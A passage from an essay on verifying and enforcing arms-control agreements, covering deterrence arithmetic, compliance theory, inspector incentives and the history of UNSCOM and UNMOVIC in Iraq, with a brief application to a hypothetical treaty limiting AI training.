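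The formula supports his point that restoring the old balance does not deter, because it makes L equal to G, so d × r would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Punishing more severely than that burdens whoever does it. Roberts quotes Iklé's warning that the injured side must be ready to make a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and also risking a faster arms race. The violator can foresee this, and may reasonably bet that nobody will make that sacrifice.

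Roberts adds a difficulty that grew as treaties took in more members. In a treaty between Washington and Moscow, cheating by one threatened the other, but a violation of a global treaty may not endanger most of its members. He writes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's.

Great powers are even harder to punish. The Abolition Debate Series' *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010) notes that smaller states would be reluctant to impose sanctions on a major power, let alone attack it. Merging inspection and enforcement would do little to change this, because an inspectorate with the legal power to sanction the United States or China would still depend on other governments to stop shipments.

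The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes thought this attention to punishment was largely misplaced. In *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), they argue that states often break treaties without having decided to. The wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to carry out its promises, or circumstances may have changed. Governments also have reasons to comply that are unrelated to sanctions. They helped to write the treaty and so built some of their own interests into it. Officials don't have time to reweigh the pros and cons of every rule, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who are used to following the rules.

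If this is right, the formula describes only a minority of cases. A state that misread a reporting rule was not pursuing a gain, and a larger L would not have prevented the mistake. The Chayeses' approach, which became known as the managerial school, treats non-compliance as a problem to solve together through dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They think governments seldom use sanctions because sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also think overall compliance need only reach an "acceptable" level, one that protects the interests behind the treaty.

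In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties but doubt that this reveals much. They imagine a school board member who goes to concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals has switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, so if most treaties ask for little more than governments would have done anyway, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary.

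They support this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% will hold if each violation brings two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the logic applies more widely. A good compliance record cannot show that enforcement is unnecessary, though this does not prove that stronger enforcement would have produced more ambitious treaties. The Chayeses had already called the tendency to comply a useful assumption, not a finding, because no statistic could test it. They asked how anyone should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

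An agreement that really restrained AI training would require the leading developer to give up a great deal, so G would be large and help with paperwork would not be enough. But a new agreement with vague thresholds and untested reporting rules would also produce many honest mistakes. It makes sense to begin with consultation, as the Chayeses recommend, and to set a deadline after which penalties follow. The deadline would have to be short, because a stalling government can look much like a confused one. War on the Rocks points out that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

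Antonia Chayes returned to Iklé's question in her 2006 article and doubted that sanctions could deter a leadership determined to build nuclear weapons. She saw more promise in verification's other purpose, reassuring states that others are complying. The deterrence formula leaves out this benefit. A trusted inspectorate can be worth having even where its reports lead to no punishment, because it spares honest governments from arming against a threat that does not exist.

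### Inspectors with interests of their own

The calculations above assume that inspectors report what they see. Economists use principal–agent theory to study what happens when they don't. A principal hires an agent for a job that the principal cannot fully observe, and the agent has interests of his own. Here the principals are the governments that run the agreement, and the agent is the inspector in the data centre.

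Bribery is the simplest case. Suppose an inspector who finds a violation can impose the penalty of 100 himself, and does so nine times in ten. The violator expects to lose 90, so he would pay up to that much for the inspector's silence. If a bribe has a one in four chance of coming to light, and the inspector would then lose a career worth 40, he expects to lose only 10 by taking it. Any bribe between 10 and 90 leaves both better off.

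If the power to punish moves to a board that acts on three findings in ten, the inspector's silence is worth only 30. That leaves less room for a bribe, but only because punishment is less likely, which also weakens deterrence. If the board always acts, silence is worth the full 100. The board also cannot act on a file that the inspector never sends. Splitting inspection from enforcement therefore does little to stop an inspector from selling his silence. It would help more to send two inspectors who do not know each other, or to have the power records go straight to headquarters so that no single person can suppress them.

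Separating inspection from enforcement better protects companies against extortion. An inspector who can also punish can threaten an innocent company with an invented violation and offer to drop it for a bribe. The threat is much weaker if someone else has to examine the evidence before the company can be penalised. Separation also prevents the inspector from trading a lighter penalty for a favour.

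Inspectors can be captured without being bribed. They may hope to work for the industry, or they may come to see its problems as its managers do after meeting them every month. They also need the inspected party's cooperation on the next visit. An inspector who must also impose the fine faces all of these pressures at once, and may prefer to record a violation as a misunderstanding. Auditors have an even clearer motive to be lenient when the company they check chooses and pays them, and field evidence confirms that this biases their reports.

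The bias can also go the other way, because an agency that earns its budget or reputation by punishing people has a reason to find violations. Something similar can happen when a government both judges a rival and decides how to respond. Chayes read the classified minutes of the commission in which Washington and Moscow discussed compliance with their early nuclear treaties. She reports that there was little cooperation and much finger-pointing in the Reagan years, and that the administration's reports to Congress focused on minor technical issues. She had served in the previous administration, so she was not a neutral reader. She also notes that UNMOVIC, the United Nations team that inspected Iraq just before the 2003 invasion, was more accurate than American intelligence. This is only one case, but it is what the theory would predict, since UNMOVIC had less stake in the answer.

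Even an independent inspector may have a motive to shade a report. If he knows that the word "violation" will lead to an embargo, or to a war he opposes, he may choose a softer word even though others will make the decision. This is a drawback of agreeing consequences in advance, because the more reliably punishment follows a finding, the more pressure the inspector is under when he writes it. It is one reason to expect d to fall when r rises, as it does in the third regime in the table.

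A separate enforcer is most useful when it can learn something that the inspector missed or left out. It needs the raw evidence and staff who can interpret that evidence, and it should hear the accused party's explanation. If it receives only a two-page summary and spends its meetings discussing relations with the accused government, it adds delay without correcting errors.

Delays and vetoes add up quickly. Suppose three bodies must approve a penalty in turn, and each independently approves a well-founded one four times in five. A well-founded penalty then goes through only 51% of the time. If inspectors detect 70% of violations, d × r is 0.36, which is still enough to deter cheating in the compute example. A fourth body with the same approval rate lowers it to 0.29, which is too low.

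## Staffing the inspectorate and handling intelligence: UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1999

Inspectors who cannot punish anyone may still depend on governments that can. UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission that inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, had no power to punish, and its inspectors had instructions to answer only to the UN. But member states lent it most of those inspectors, as well as aircraft, and gave it much secret intelligence. The United States was its main supplier of intelligence and also wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power.

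### A direct line to the Security Council

The Security Council provided for UNSCOM in Resolution 687 of April 1991, part of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and accept inspections indefinitely. UNSCOM handled the chemical, biological and missile work, and the IAEA handled the nuclear programme.

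In *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq*, Duelfer, who was UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, describes the bargain. If Iraq disarmed, the UN Security Council could lift the sanctions it had imposed after the invasion of Kuwait. If Iraq refused, force was possible, because the Council had acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Iraq had to declare all its weapons and prove that it had got rid of them. The inspectors had only to check the declarations and report to the Council, which would decide whether to lift the sanctions.

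UNSCOM was a subsidiary body of the Council and reported to it directly, without a board of governors in between like the IAEA's. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that a spokesman for Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told reporters Annan had "no operational oversight" of UNSCOM. Reporting directly to the Council gave the inspectors' reports unusual weight, but only as long as the Council's members agreed about Iraq.

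Inspectors could enter any site without notice, take documents and samples, interview staff, install cameras and photograph the country from the air. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, calls this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into practice. According to Tucker, Iraq at first rejected the proposed rules, then accepted them on 14 May 1991 after heavy pressure from the Security Council.

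### Why UNSCOM had to borrow

UNSCOM needed people who could recognise a disguised weapons plant, and most of them worked for governments. It relied mainly on seconded staff, inspectors whom governments lent but continued to pay. According to Tucker, hundreds of them came from a small group of countries, often from national defence laboratories, for two weeks or more at a time. Their expertise mattered at Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant in the desert that Iraq said made animal feed and a pesticide. Inspectors noticed that its spray drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to be inhaled deep into the lungs.

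Governments also supplied the aircraft. At first the UN leased a plane that Tucker called "barely airworthy" from the Romanian national airline. Germany began providing military transport planes in August 1991 and later supplied helicopters and pilots.

UNSCOM needed intelligence because Iraq's declarations were false. In June 1991 a human source helped IAEA inspectors understand some large saucer-shaped objects that had puzzled American analysts. They were calutrons, giant electromagnets for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers trucked them to a barracks and kept the inspectors out until the trucks had left. With the help of American satellites, UNSCOM's headquarters traced the trucks to Fallujah, where the inspectors arrived just as the trucks were pulling out. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but Iraq could no longer pretend it had no enrichment programme.

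Satellite photographs were too secret for UNSCOM's staff to keep, so the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane, which began flying over Iraq in September 1991. UNSCOM chose the sites to photograph and kept the developed film for its own analysts. But it had to give the American government the list of sites before each flight, so Washington always knew which ones the inspectors suspected.

Iraq also spied on the inspectors. Its agents bugged their hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and joined UNSCOM's staff in Baghdad. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995 and met UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus. Tucker writes that Kamel recognised Ekéus's interpreter as one of his own spies. UNSCOM also had to warn Iraq about its flights so that Iraqi air defences would not shoot them down. Duelfer thinks perhaps only a handful of the hundreds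 of "no notice" inspections surprised anyone.

After 1992, inspectors repeatedly raided suspect sites and found nothing. UNSCOM therefore began to investigate how Iraq hid things, which brought it into contact with the units that also protected Saddam Hussein.

### What the inspectors found and destroyed

By the end of 1998, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported. It had also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and about 4,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making them. These figures come from *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), the report of a review panel that the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim chaired for the Security Council. The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated."

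Both governments' secrets and ordinary detective work contributed to this. According to Tucker, UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of bacterial growth medium in 1988 alone, but inspectors could find only 22 tons of it. Iraq replied that the rest had gone to four health clinics that had all burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of diagnostic medium a year, and they would have bought it in small packets because it spoils quickly after opening. The imported medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. By 1996 UNSCOM's own analysts were choosing most of the sites for surprise visits, so it relied less on foreign intelligence than it had in 1991.

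The inspectors also felt pressure to soften their reports. In May 1995, according to Duelfer, Iraq promised to satisfy Ekéus about biological weapons if he first gave the Council a favourable report on missiles and chemical weapons. Support for sanctions was weakening, and France wanted monthly reports that would assure the Council of progress. Ekéus submitted a report that left out some of his experts' doubts. Iraq's admission in return was small and misleading, as Kamel's defection soon showed. Ekéus had no authority to lift or maintain the sanctions, but he still had to consider what the Council would do with his report.

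Some questions remained open in 1998. Iraq said it had lost 550 shells filled with mustard gas, and it could not account for 500 bombs or explain its work on the nerve agent VX. The Amorim panel found critical gaps in the biological file. It also mentioned a possible "point of impasse", because the inspectors had been learning less in recent years. *Some long-term effects of UNSCOM* (Duelfer, 2021) says the inspectors were right to call Iraq's chemical declarations incomplete, but that the errors were arguably too small to matter militarily.

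### From a limited raid to eavesdropping

In January 1993 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM's aircraft fly into the country, and American, British and French planes responded with a limited bombing raid. Washington also had a grievance unrelated to UNSCOM, because Iraq had moved anti-aircraft missiles into the southern no-fly zone. The Bush administration had demanded on 6 January that Iraq remove them, according to Jamieson's (2015) history for the US Air Force. Jamieson writes that the missiles were provocative but did not violate UN resolutions. It is therefore hard to say how far the raid was meant to help the inspectors.

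UNSCOM's involvement with American intelligence deepened from the mid-1990s through two eavesdropping operations. Its leaders approved one and apparently knew nothing about the other.

#### The scanners

The best account of the approved operation is Lippman and Gellman (1999), *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, a Washington Post article sourced to American and UN officials. In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working as an UNSCOM inspector, suggested that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners to pick up the messages of the units hiding the weapons. Ekéus approved the idea, and the operation began in 1996. Inspectors recorded the traffic and delivered the tapes by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material, but the inspectors learned this only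 after the analysts had decoded the tapes, too late to catch anyone.

The same security forces guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein, using the same encrypted frequencies. Ekéus said he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. Ritter said that if his team picked up anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it" (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*), but the foreign analysts who received the tapes had no obvious reason to discard such information.

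In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and replaced the hand-held scanners with automatic equipment that sent the intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals intelligence service. American officials said inspectors' lives would have been in danger if Iraq had discovered the scanners. Ritter said the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw because it wanted full control. Both explanations may be true.

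Israel had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied only partial ones. Within UNSCOM, it showed them only to Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, and to his deputy, Duelfer. American officials insisted that they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. Lippman and Gellman point out that UNSCOM could not check this, because Washington alone controlled the flow of data. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to see the raw material at the NSA's headquarters. Ritter resigned in August 1998, saying that UNSCOM had not received a single briefing from the new system.

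#### The camera relays

The evidence for the other operation is weaker. It comes mostly from Gellman (1999), a Washington Post report of 2 March that cited documents and unnamed American officials. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and its inspectors originally had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman, the Americans who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. He reported that these messages had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector told him, "We don't have an interest in the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

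An official told Gellman that the United States wanted its own access to these communications in case UNSCOM stopped operating. Others said they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes with Iraq high enough to justify the risk. They did not tell Ekéus or Butler. Gellman's sources said the CIA did tell Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

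Gellman also reports that the chief American engineer told UNSCOM so little about his "maintenance" trips that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, James Moore. Moore was a US Air Force colonel, and Washington eventually recalled him, though Gellman does not say the dispute was the reason. But any government that lends an inspectorate its head of operations can recall him when he asks questions it does not want to answer.

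### What officials admitted in 1999

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe published the first disclosures on 6 January 1999. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* traces them to sources in Annan's office. These sources may have had a motive, because Annan's staff reportedly wanted Butler removed, believing the UN could never lift sanctions while he ran the inspections.

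Within two days American officials had confirmed that the scanner operation had taken place and that Washington had kept some of the intercepts for itself. Until then they had denied using such intelligence for American purposes. They now called the extra information a bonus, said it had been of little value against the Iraqi government, and blamed Iraq for having the same people guard both its weapons and its leader. Since the government at fault confirmed the operation, there is little reason to doubt that it happened.

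Nobody in authority confirmed the antennas in the camera relays. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, would not comment on them, but said nobody had ever seen UNSCOM as a precedent for other arms control. Ekéus told Gellman he thought the story "can't be true", because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed. Butler declined an interview, but an associate quoted him as saying that if the reports were true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". Ekéus's objection is reasonable, but American officials had earlier denied placing agents on UN teams and would not repeat the denial after the new report.

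Officials also gave conflicting accounts of whether individual inspectors shared their findings with their governments. Ekéus told Lynch that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to tell their own governments what they found. A senior American official said on 7 January that Americans on UNSCOM's teams worked only for UNSCOM, but that "afterwards, of course", they were debriefed. If both accounts were right, Americans were routinely breaking their contracts with the UN.

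The press reports did not agree either. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that the New York Times described a single CIA agent who went to Baghdad to set up an eavesdropping device, while Time magazine reported that several military intelligence officers planted bugs. In *Clinton's Other War* (1999), Mother Jones quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, answering "I don't" when a reporter asked where he drew the line between spying and gathering information.

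### December 1998, day by day

Iraq had stopped inspections on 5 August 1998. In September the Council offered to review Iraq's compliance as a whole if it cooperated again, but did not promise to lift sanctions. On 31 October Iraq also stopped the monitoring of known sites. President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which provided aid to Iraqi opposition groups, the same day. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 11 November. Three days later Iraq agreed to cooperate, in time to avoid American and British strikes, and the inspectors returned on 17 November. The Council then waited for UNSCOM and the IAEA to report whether Iraq was cooperating.

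On 13 December, before either had reported, the United States and Britain ordered their forces to attack Iraq on 16 December. According to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Unceartain After Strikes on Iraq*, they did so in anticipation of a negative report from UNSCOM.

In a letter dated 14 December, the IAEA said that Iraq had given it the necessary level of cooperation. Butler's report, dated the next day, said that Iraq had withheld documents, offered nothing new about its biological weapons or VX, and blocked some inspections outright. He concluded that Iraq "did not provide the full cooperation it promised on 14 November." Annan sent both reports to the Council with a covering letter, the United Nations' *Letter Dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), which summed up Butler's findings as a "mixed picture". The IAEA and UNSCOM did not necessarily contradict each other,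 since the nuclear file was nearly complete and the biological one was not.

Butler pulled the inspectors out of Iraq before the bombing, and they had left by 16 December. Council members were meeting that day to consider the reports when they learned that the first missiles had hit Iraq. FAIR, an American media watchdog, has pointed out that newspapers later often wrote that Iraq had expelled the inspectors.

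Operation Desert Fox lasted 70 hours and ended on 19 December. American and British forces fired about 415 cruise missiles and flew 650 sorties. Russia and China called the strikes illegal, and Moscow recalled its ambassador from Washington. On 17 December Butler denied having colluded with the Americans and said of his report, "It danced to nobody's tune." The next day the American defence secretary, William Cohen, said the attack was not meant to destabilise the regime.

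Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, published the military's target list by category:

| Category | Targets | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces and ministries | 20 | 18 |
| "WMD security", including the secret police and Saddam's guards | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
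| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic (an oil facility near Basra) | 1 | 1 |

Arkin counted 49 of the 100 targets as belonging to the regime itself and only 13 as facilities for chemical, biological or missile work. He writes that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the pilots' targeting folders. His evidence was the target list and conversations with almost a dozen unnamed officers and analysts. Eleven days earlier, Lynch had written that it was unclear whether the intelligence had guided the bombing, but that several of the organisations UNSCOM had been studying were hit.

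The American commander would bomb only sites that his staff had identified with high certainty, and few weapons sites met that standard, so the list does not prove that the attack was a pretext for removing Saddam. But the inspectors had studied Iraq's security forces to learn how Iraq hid its weapons, and those forces were now among the targets. If Arkin is right, this was a clear failure to keep verification evidence separate from military planning.

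### Did Butler's report cause the strikes?

Planning for the attack began long before Butler wrote his report. Arkin dates the target list to discussions in October and says that a plan was ready by November. The order of 13 December came two days before the report. The timetable was strict because the planners wanted to strike before Ramadan. But a government can prepare an attack without being committed to it, and the same two governments had called off a strike in November when Iraq backed down. They also did not need Butler's report to know that Iraq had obstructed inspections since then.

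Russian, Chinese and UN officials went further, telling reporters that Butler had helped Washington by playing down the problems in advance, in meetings with Annan and on visits to Moscow and Paris. Ritter called the December inspections "a set-up" in a New York Post interview that Dixon quotes in a left-wing weekly. He said that American officials had pushed the inspectors to provoke a crisis. Ritter knew UNSCOM well but had left in August, so he did not witness these inspections. Butler maintained that his findings were factual and came from UNSCOM's own experts.

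The report was probably the occasion for the strikes rather than their cause. Washington and London had already decided what they would do if Iraq failed to cooperate, and probably expected Butler to report that it had not cooperated. His findings still mattered, because the strikes would have been very hard to defend if he had found full cooperation. UNSCOM had no legal power to punish Iraq, but its report helped to justify an attack that the two governments launched before the Council had discussed the report, judged the evidence or decided on a response.

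### The remedies of 1999 and 2000

On 30 January 1999 the Security Council asked Amorim's panel how to restart inspections. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was hardly hostile to the inspectors. Even so, its report of 27 March in effect proposed that inspectors borrow less from governments.

Amorim and his colleagues wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever possible and to limit its use of "cost-free" personnel, the UN's term for staff whose governments pay them. They asked for a long-term, adequate and independent source of funding. They also wanted the inspectors to have better laboratories of their own, procure their monitoring equipment independently and draw their own conclusions from aerial photographs. Relations with intelligence agencies were to be "one-way only", so governments could give the inspectors information but should get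 none back. Inspectors were to confine their public comments to facts and leave political judgments to the Council.

The Council then argued for most of the year. In April Britain and the Netherlands proposed keeping sanctions until a new agency could certify that Iraq had disarmed, while Russia wanted to lift them as soon as monitoring began. Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Disarmament Panel Makes Recommendations on Iraq* (1999) reports that Iraq rejected the panel's plan altogether and demanded an immediate end to sanctions. Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC did not inspect Iraq until 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

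UNMOVIC's organisational plan, United Nations (2000), adopted most of the panel's ideas on staffing and intelligence. Most staff would be UN employees, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Only the chairman and one office would receive intelligence from governments, and the head of that office would share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. Intelligence would flow "one-way only", although the office could ask governments to clarify their information and tell them what it would find useful.

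| What UNSCOM needed | Who lent it | What the lender could learn | Remedy proposed in 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons experts | Several governments | Whatever inspectors told them afterwards | UN contracts and pay, with lent experts only by special approval |
| Aerial photographs | Mainly the United States | Which sites UNSCOM suspected | The UN's own analysis of images |
| Decoding of intercepted messages | Israel, Britain and the United States, then the United States alone | How Saddam's security forces worked | A single office for intelligence, with no flow back |
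| Engineers for the camera relays | The United States | Reportedly, Iraqi army communications | Independent procurement, with a UN division in charge of maintenance |

A one-way rule would have prevented the NSA from running the scanner operation as it did in 1998, when it took in the raw intercepts and gave back only extracts. But no rule about the flow of information would have stopped the hidden antennas, because the people who installed them were already deceiving UNSCOM. UN employment makes such deception harder, but a UN employee can still secretly work for a government.

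The one-way rule also has a gap that would be hard to close, because inspectors who tell an intelligence agency what information would be useful also reveal what they do not know and where they plan to look. Without this guidance, the agency may send them little of value.

Independence also has disadvantages. The UN plan notes that about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and their knowledge of Iraq was hard to replace. Intelligence agencies may also share less with a more international body. In *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999), Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, says that sharing secrets with all member states "won't work". The panel's partial answer was that it expected governments to provide more information if they trusted the inspectors to keep it safe.

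### What finished UNSCOM

Ritter told Weiner that "the U.S. killed UNSCOM". Vest and Madsen also blame American manipulation, particularly the use of UNSCOM to gather information for future bombing. Duelfer instead thinks inspections were bound to fail because the Security Council would not enforce its own demands. He was UNSCOM's deputy chairman and, if Gellman's sources are right, knew about the hidden antennas, so he had good reason to look for the cause elsewhere. Ritter had resigned in anger at Washington, so he was not neutral either.

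The order of events favours Duelfer's explanation. Iraq was hiding calutrons in June 1991, years before any inspector carried a scanner. It stopped inspections and then monitoring in 1998, months before the newspapers published their disclosures. The Council was already divided by then. Russia had an agreement to develop Iraqi oil fields once sanctions ended, and sanctions were hurting Iraqi civilians much more than their leaders.

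Iraq had also learned that it would not be punished for minor obstruction. Duelfer asks whether the Council would go to war because one inspector could not get into a building that might be empty. The secretary-general then agreed to mediate between Iraq and UNSCOM over access to sensitive sites. In Duelfer's view, this turned the inspectors from judges of Iraq's case into one of two parties to a dispute. Finally, the regime believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved it in its war with Iran. It valued such weapons more than the oil revenue it would get for giving them up, and making the inspectors more independent could not have changed that.

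But Duelfer underrates how much the inspectors' connection with American intelligence contributed to the division he describes. He lists Iraq's claim that the inspectors were serving Washington as one of its tactics for discrediting them. By March 1999 the claim seemed partly true. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites officials and diplomats at the UN who thought the January reports had made the inspection system less likely to survive. Some of them feared damage to other UN disarmament work.

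Iraq now had an honest reason to refuse access as well as its dishonest ones. Its leaders had seen that information about their security forces could help someone bomb them, a stark example of the transparency–security trade-off. American policy further discouraged cooperation. When Clinton announced the strikes, he said the best way to end the Iraqi threat was a new government in Baghdad. A regime has little to gain from disarming if it expects its main opponent to seek its overthrow anyway.

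National intelligence made UNSCOM more effective, as the calutrons and the U-2 flights showed. The scanners' value is less certain. Ekéus said they helped UNSCOM counter Iraqi concealment, but the information always arrived too late to catch anyone in the act. The camera relays, if the reports are true, gave UNSCOM nothing. Governments helped most by giving intelligence to the inspectors, and most of the damage came from their taking it for themselves. This supports the one-way rule, even if those who proposed it could not say how to enforce it.

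### Signs of trouble in a borrowed inspectorate

A new inspectorate will probably have to borrow some experts and equipment, at least in its early years. UNSCOM's history suggests several warning signs. In 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington until Ekéus stopped this. Later, technicians on loan would not explain their work to UNSCOM's director of operations. From March 1998, a lender decided which UNSCOM officials could see the intercepts, and gave them extracts instead of the full transcripts they had once received.

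Someone at UNSCOM could see each of these at the time, but the hidden antennas were harder to detect. Gellman reports that UNSCOM's technical staff picked up bursts of radio signals from the ground when American U-2s flew over, but could not identify their source. He also reports that an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. An inspectorate that accepts lent equipment needs its own engineers who can take it apart and work out what it does.

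## Getting inspectors in when they are refused

UNSCOM had the right to enter any building in Iraq, but when a guard would not open the gate, its inspectors could only wait outside and report the refusal to New York. Any inspectorate without enforcement powers depends on others to respond to a refusal. They can negotiate, treat the refusal as a violation in itself, withhold something the host wants, threaten force from outside the country, or send soldiers in with the inspectors.

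Negotiation works well when the host has an honest objection that inspectors can work around, such as the need to protect a trade secret. But a dishonest host can use the talks to gain time to empty the building.

If a refusal counts as a violation, inspectors can report it without having to prove what a site contains. This worked in Iraq in September 1991, when armed Iraqis would not let a UN team leave a car park with documents proving that the country had a nuclear weapons programme. New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* recounts that the team's leaders, David Kay and Robert Gallucci, asked the Iraqis to beat them up rather than anyone else if it came to violence, because some of their colleagues had combat training and might have hit back. UNSCOM's chairman kept the Security Council informed, the Council issued an ultimatum, and Iraq let the team go with its papers. But the Council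 was united that year, and several of its members had just defeated Iraq in a war.

Withholding benefits had a poorer record in Iraq. Patrick Clawson, a Middle East specialist, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's collection *Iraq A New Approach* (2002) that Saddam Hussein had endured comprehensive sanctions for longer than other countries could sustain them. Clawson doubted that limited air strikes would do better, because Saddam had learned that they soon stopped and did not threaten his rule. Joseph Cirincione, another contributor, listed penalties that the Council had not yet tried, such as cutting Iraq's air, rail and postal links. When the collection appeared in August 2002, Washington was already threatening war.

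### Iraq readmits the inspectors

UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, spent its first two and a half years preparing for inspections that Iraq would not allow. On 16 September 2002 Iraq offered to let it in. Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who led UNMOVIC, later told Britain's official Iraq Inquiry (2010) that the main reason was the American military build-up, which had begun gently that spring and accelerated in the summer. Blix considered the eventual invasion illegal, so he had no obvious motive to overstate the build-up's effect. Cirincione had noticed Iraq's position softening under military pressure before it made the offer. A year earlier Baghdad had rejected anything to do with UNMOVIC, but as the threats grew it resumed talks with the UN secretary-general and hinted that it might accept inspections.

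The Security Council then strengthened the inspectors' rights. Resolution 1441, which it adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, required Iraq to give them "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" to any place, record or vehicle they wished to inspect. They could also stop traffic around a site while they worked. Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had negotiated practical arrangements with Iraq but had not settled every point. The Council made the two men's position binding on the unsettled points. Blix welcomed this because UNSCOM had spent so much time arguing with Iraq about its mandate.

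The resolution was less clear about what would follow a refusal. The UN Security Council decided that false declarations and any failure to cooperate fully would be a "further material breach", to be reported to the Council "for assessment". It had therefore decided in advance much of what would count as non-compliance, but not how it would respond. American officials held that they could use force without a further decision. France and Germany had tried and failed to include a requirement for a second resolution. Blix thought his job was to provide evidence, and that only the Council could judge whether Iraq was in breach and authorise a war. The governments could all vote for the text because each interpreted it in its own way.

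Inspections began on 27 November. UNMOVIC carried out 731 before they stopped, at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. An UNMOVIC report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, written after more than 550 inspections, states that all of them took place without notice and that Iraq gave prompt access in almost every case. UNMOVIC had better access than UNSCOM ever did, although its staff were UN employees with no more power to punish Iraq than UNSCOM's inspectors had.

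UNMOVIC also got weapons destroyed. Iraq had declared a missile, the Al Samoud 2, and insisted its range was within the permitted 150 kilometres. An international panel of experts calculated that it exceeded that limit, and Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision on 1 March 2003. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, his statement to the Council on 7 March, Blix (2003) said, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles by then and 55 by 11 March, according to the IAEA (2003). Arms Control Today gives a final total of 72. In June, Blix counted 50 destroyed out of 75, but he included only the missiles Iraq had declared as deployed. He added that half the declared warheads and 98% of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left.

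### Open doors and missing answers

Blix told the Council on 7 March that the inspectors had faced far fewer difficulties over access than UNSCOM, and that this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure." But access did not produce the explanations they wanted. RFE/RL reported ElBaradei's complaint that Iraq was giving inspectors access without supplying the additional evidence he needed. The inspectors asked to interview 54 Iraqi scientists in private, and only 14 did so. Blix (2003) said in his final briefing, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, that the long list of unaccounted-for weapons had not got any shorter.

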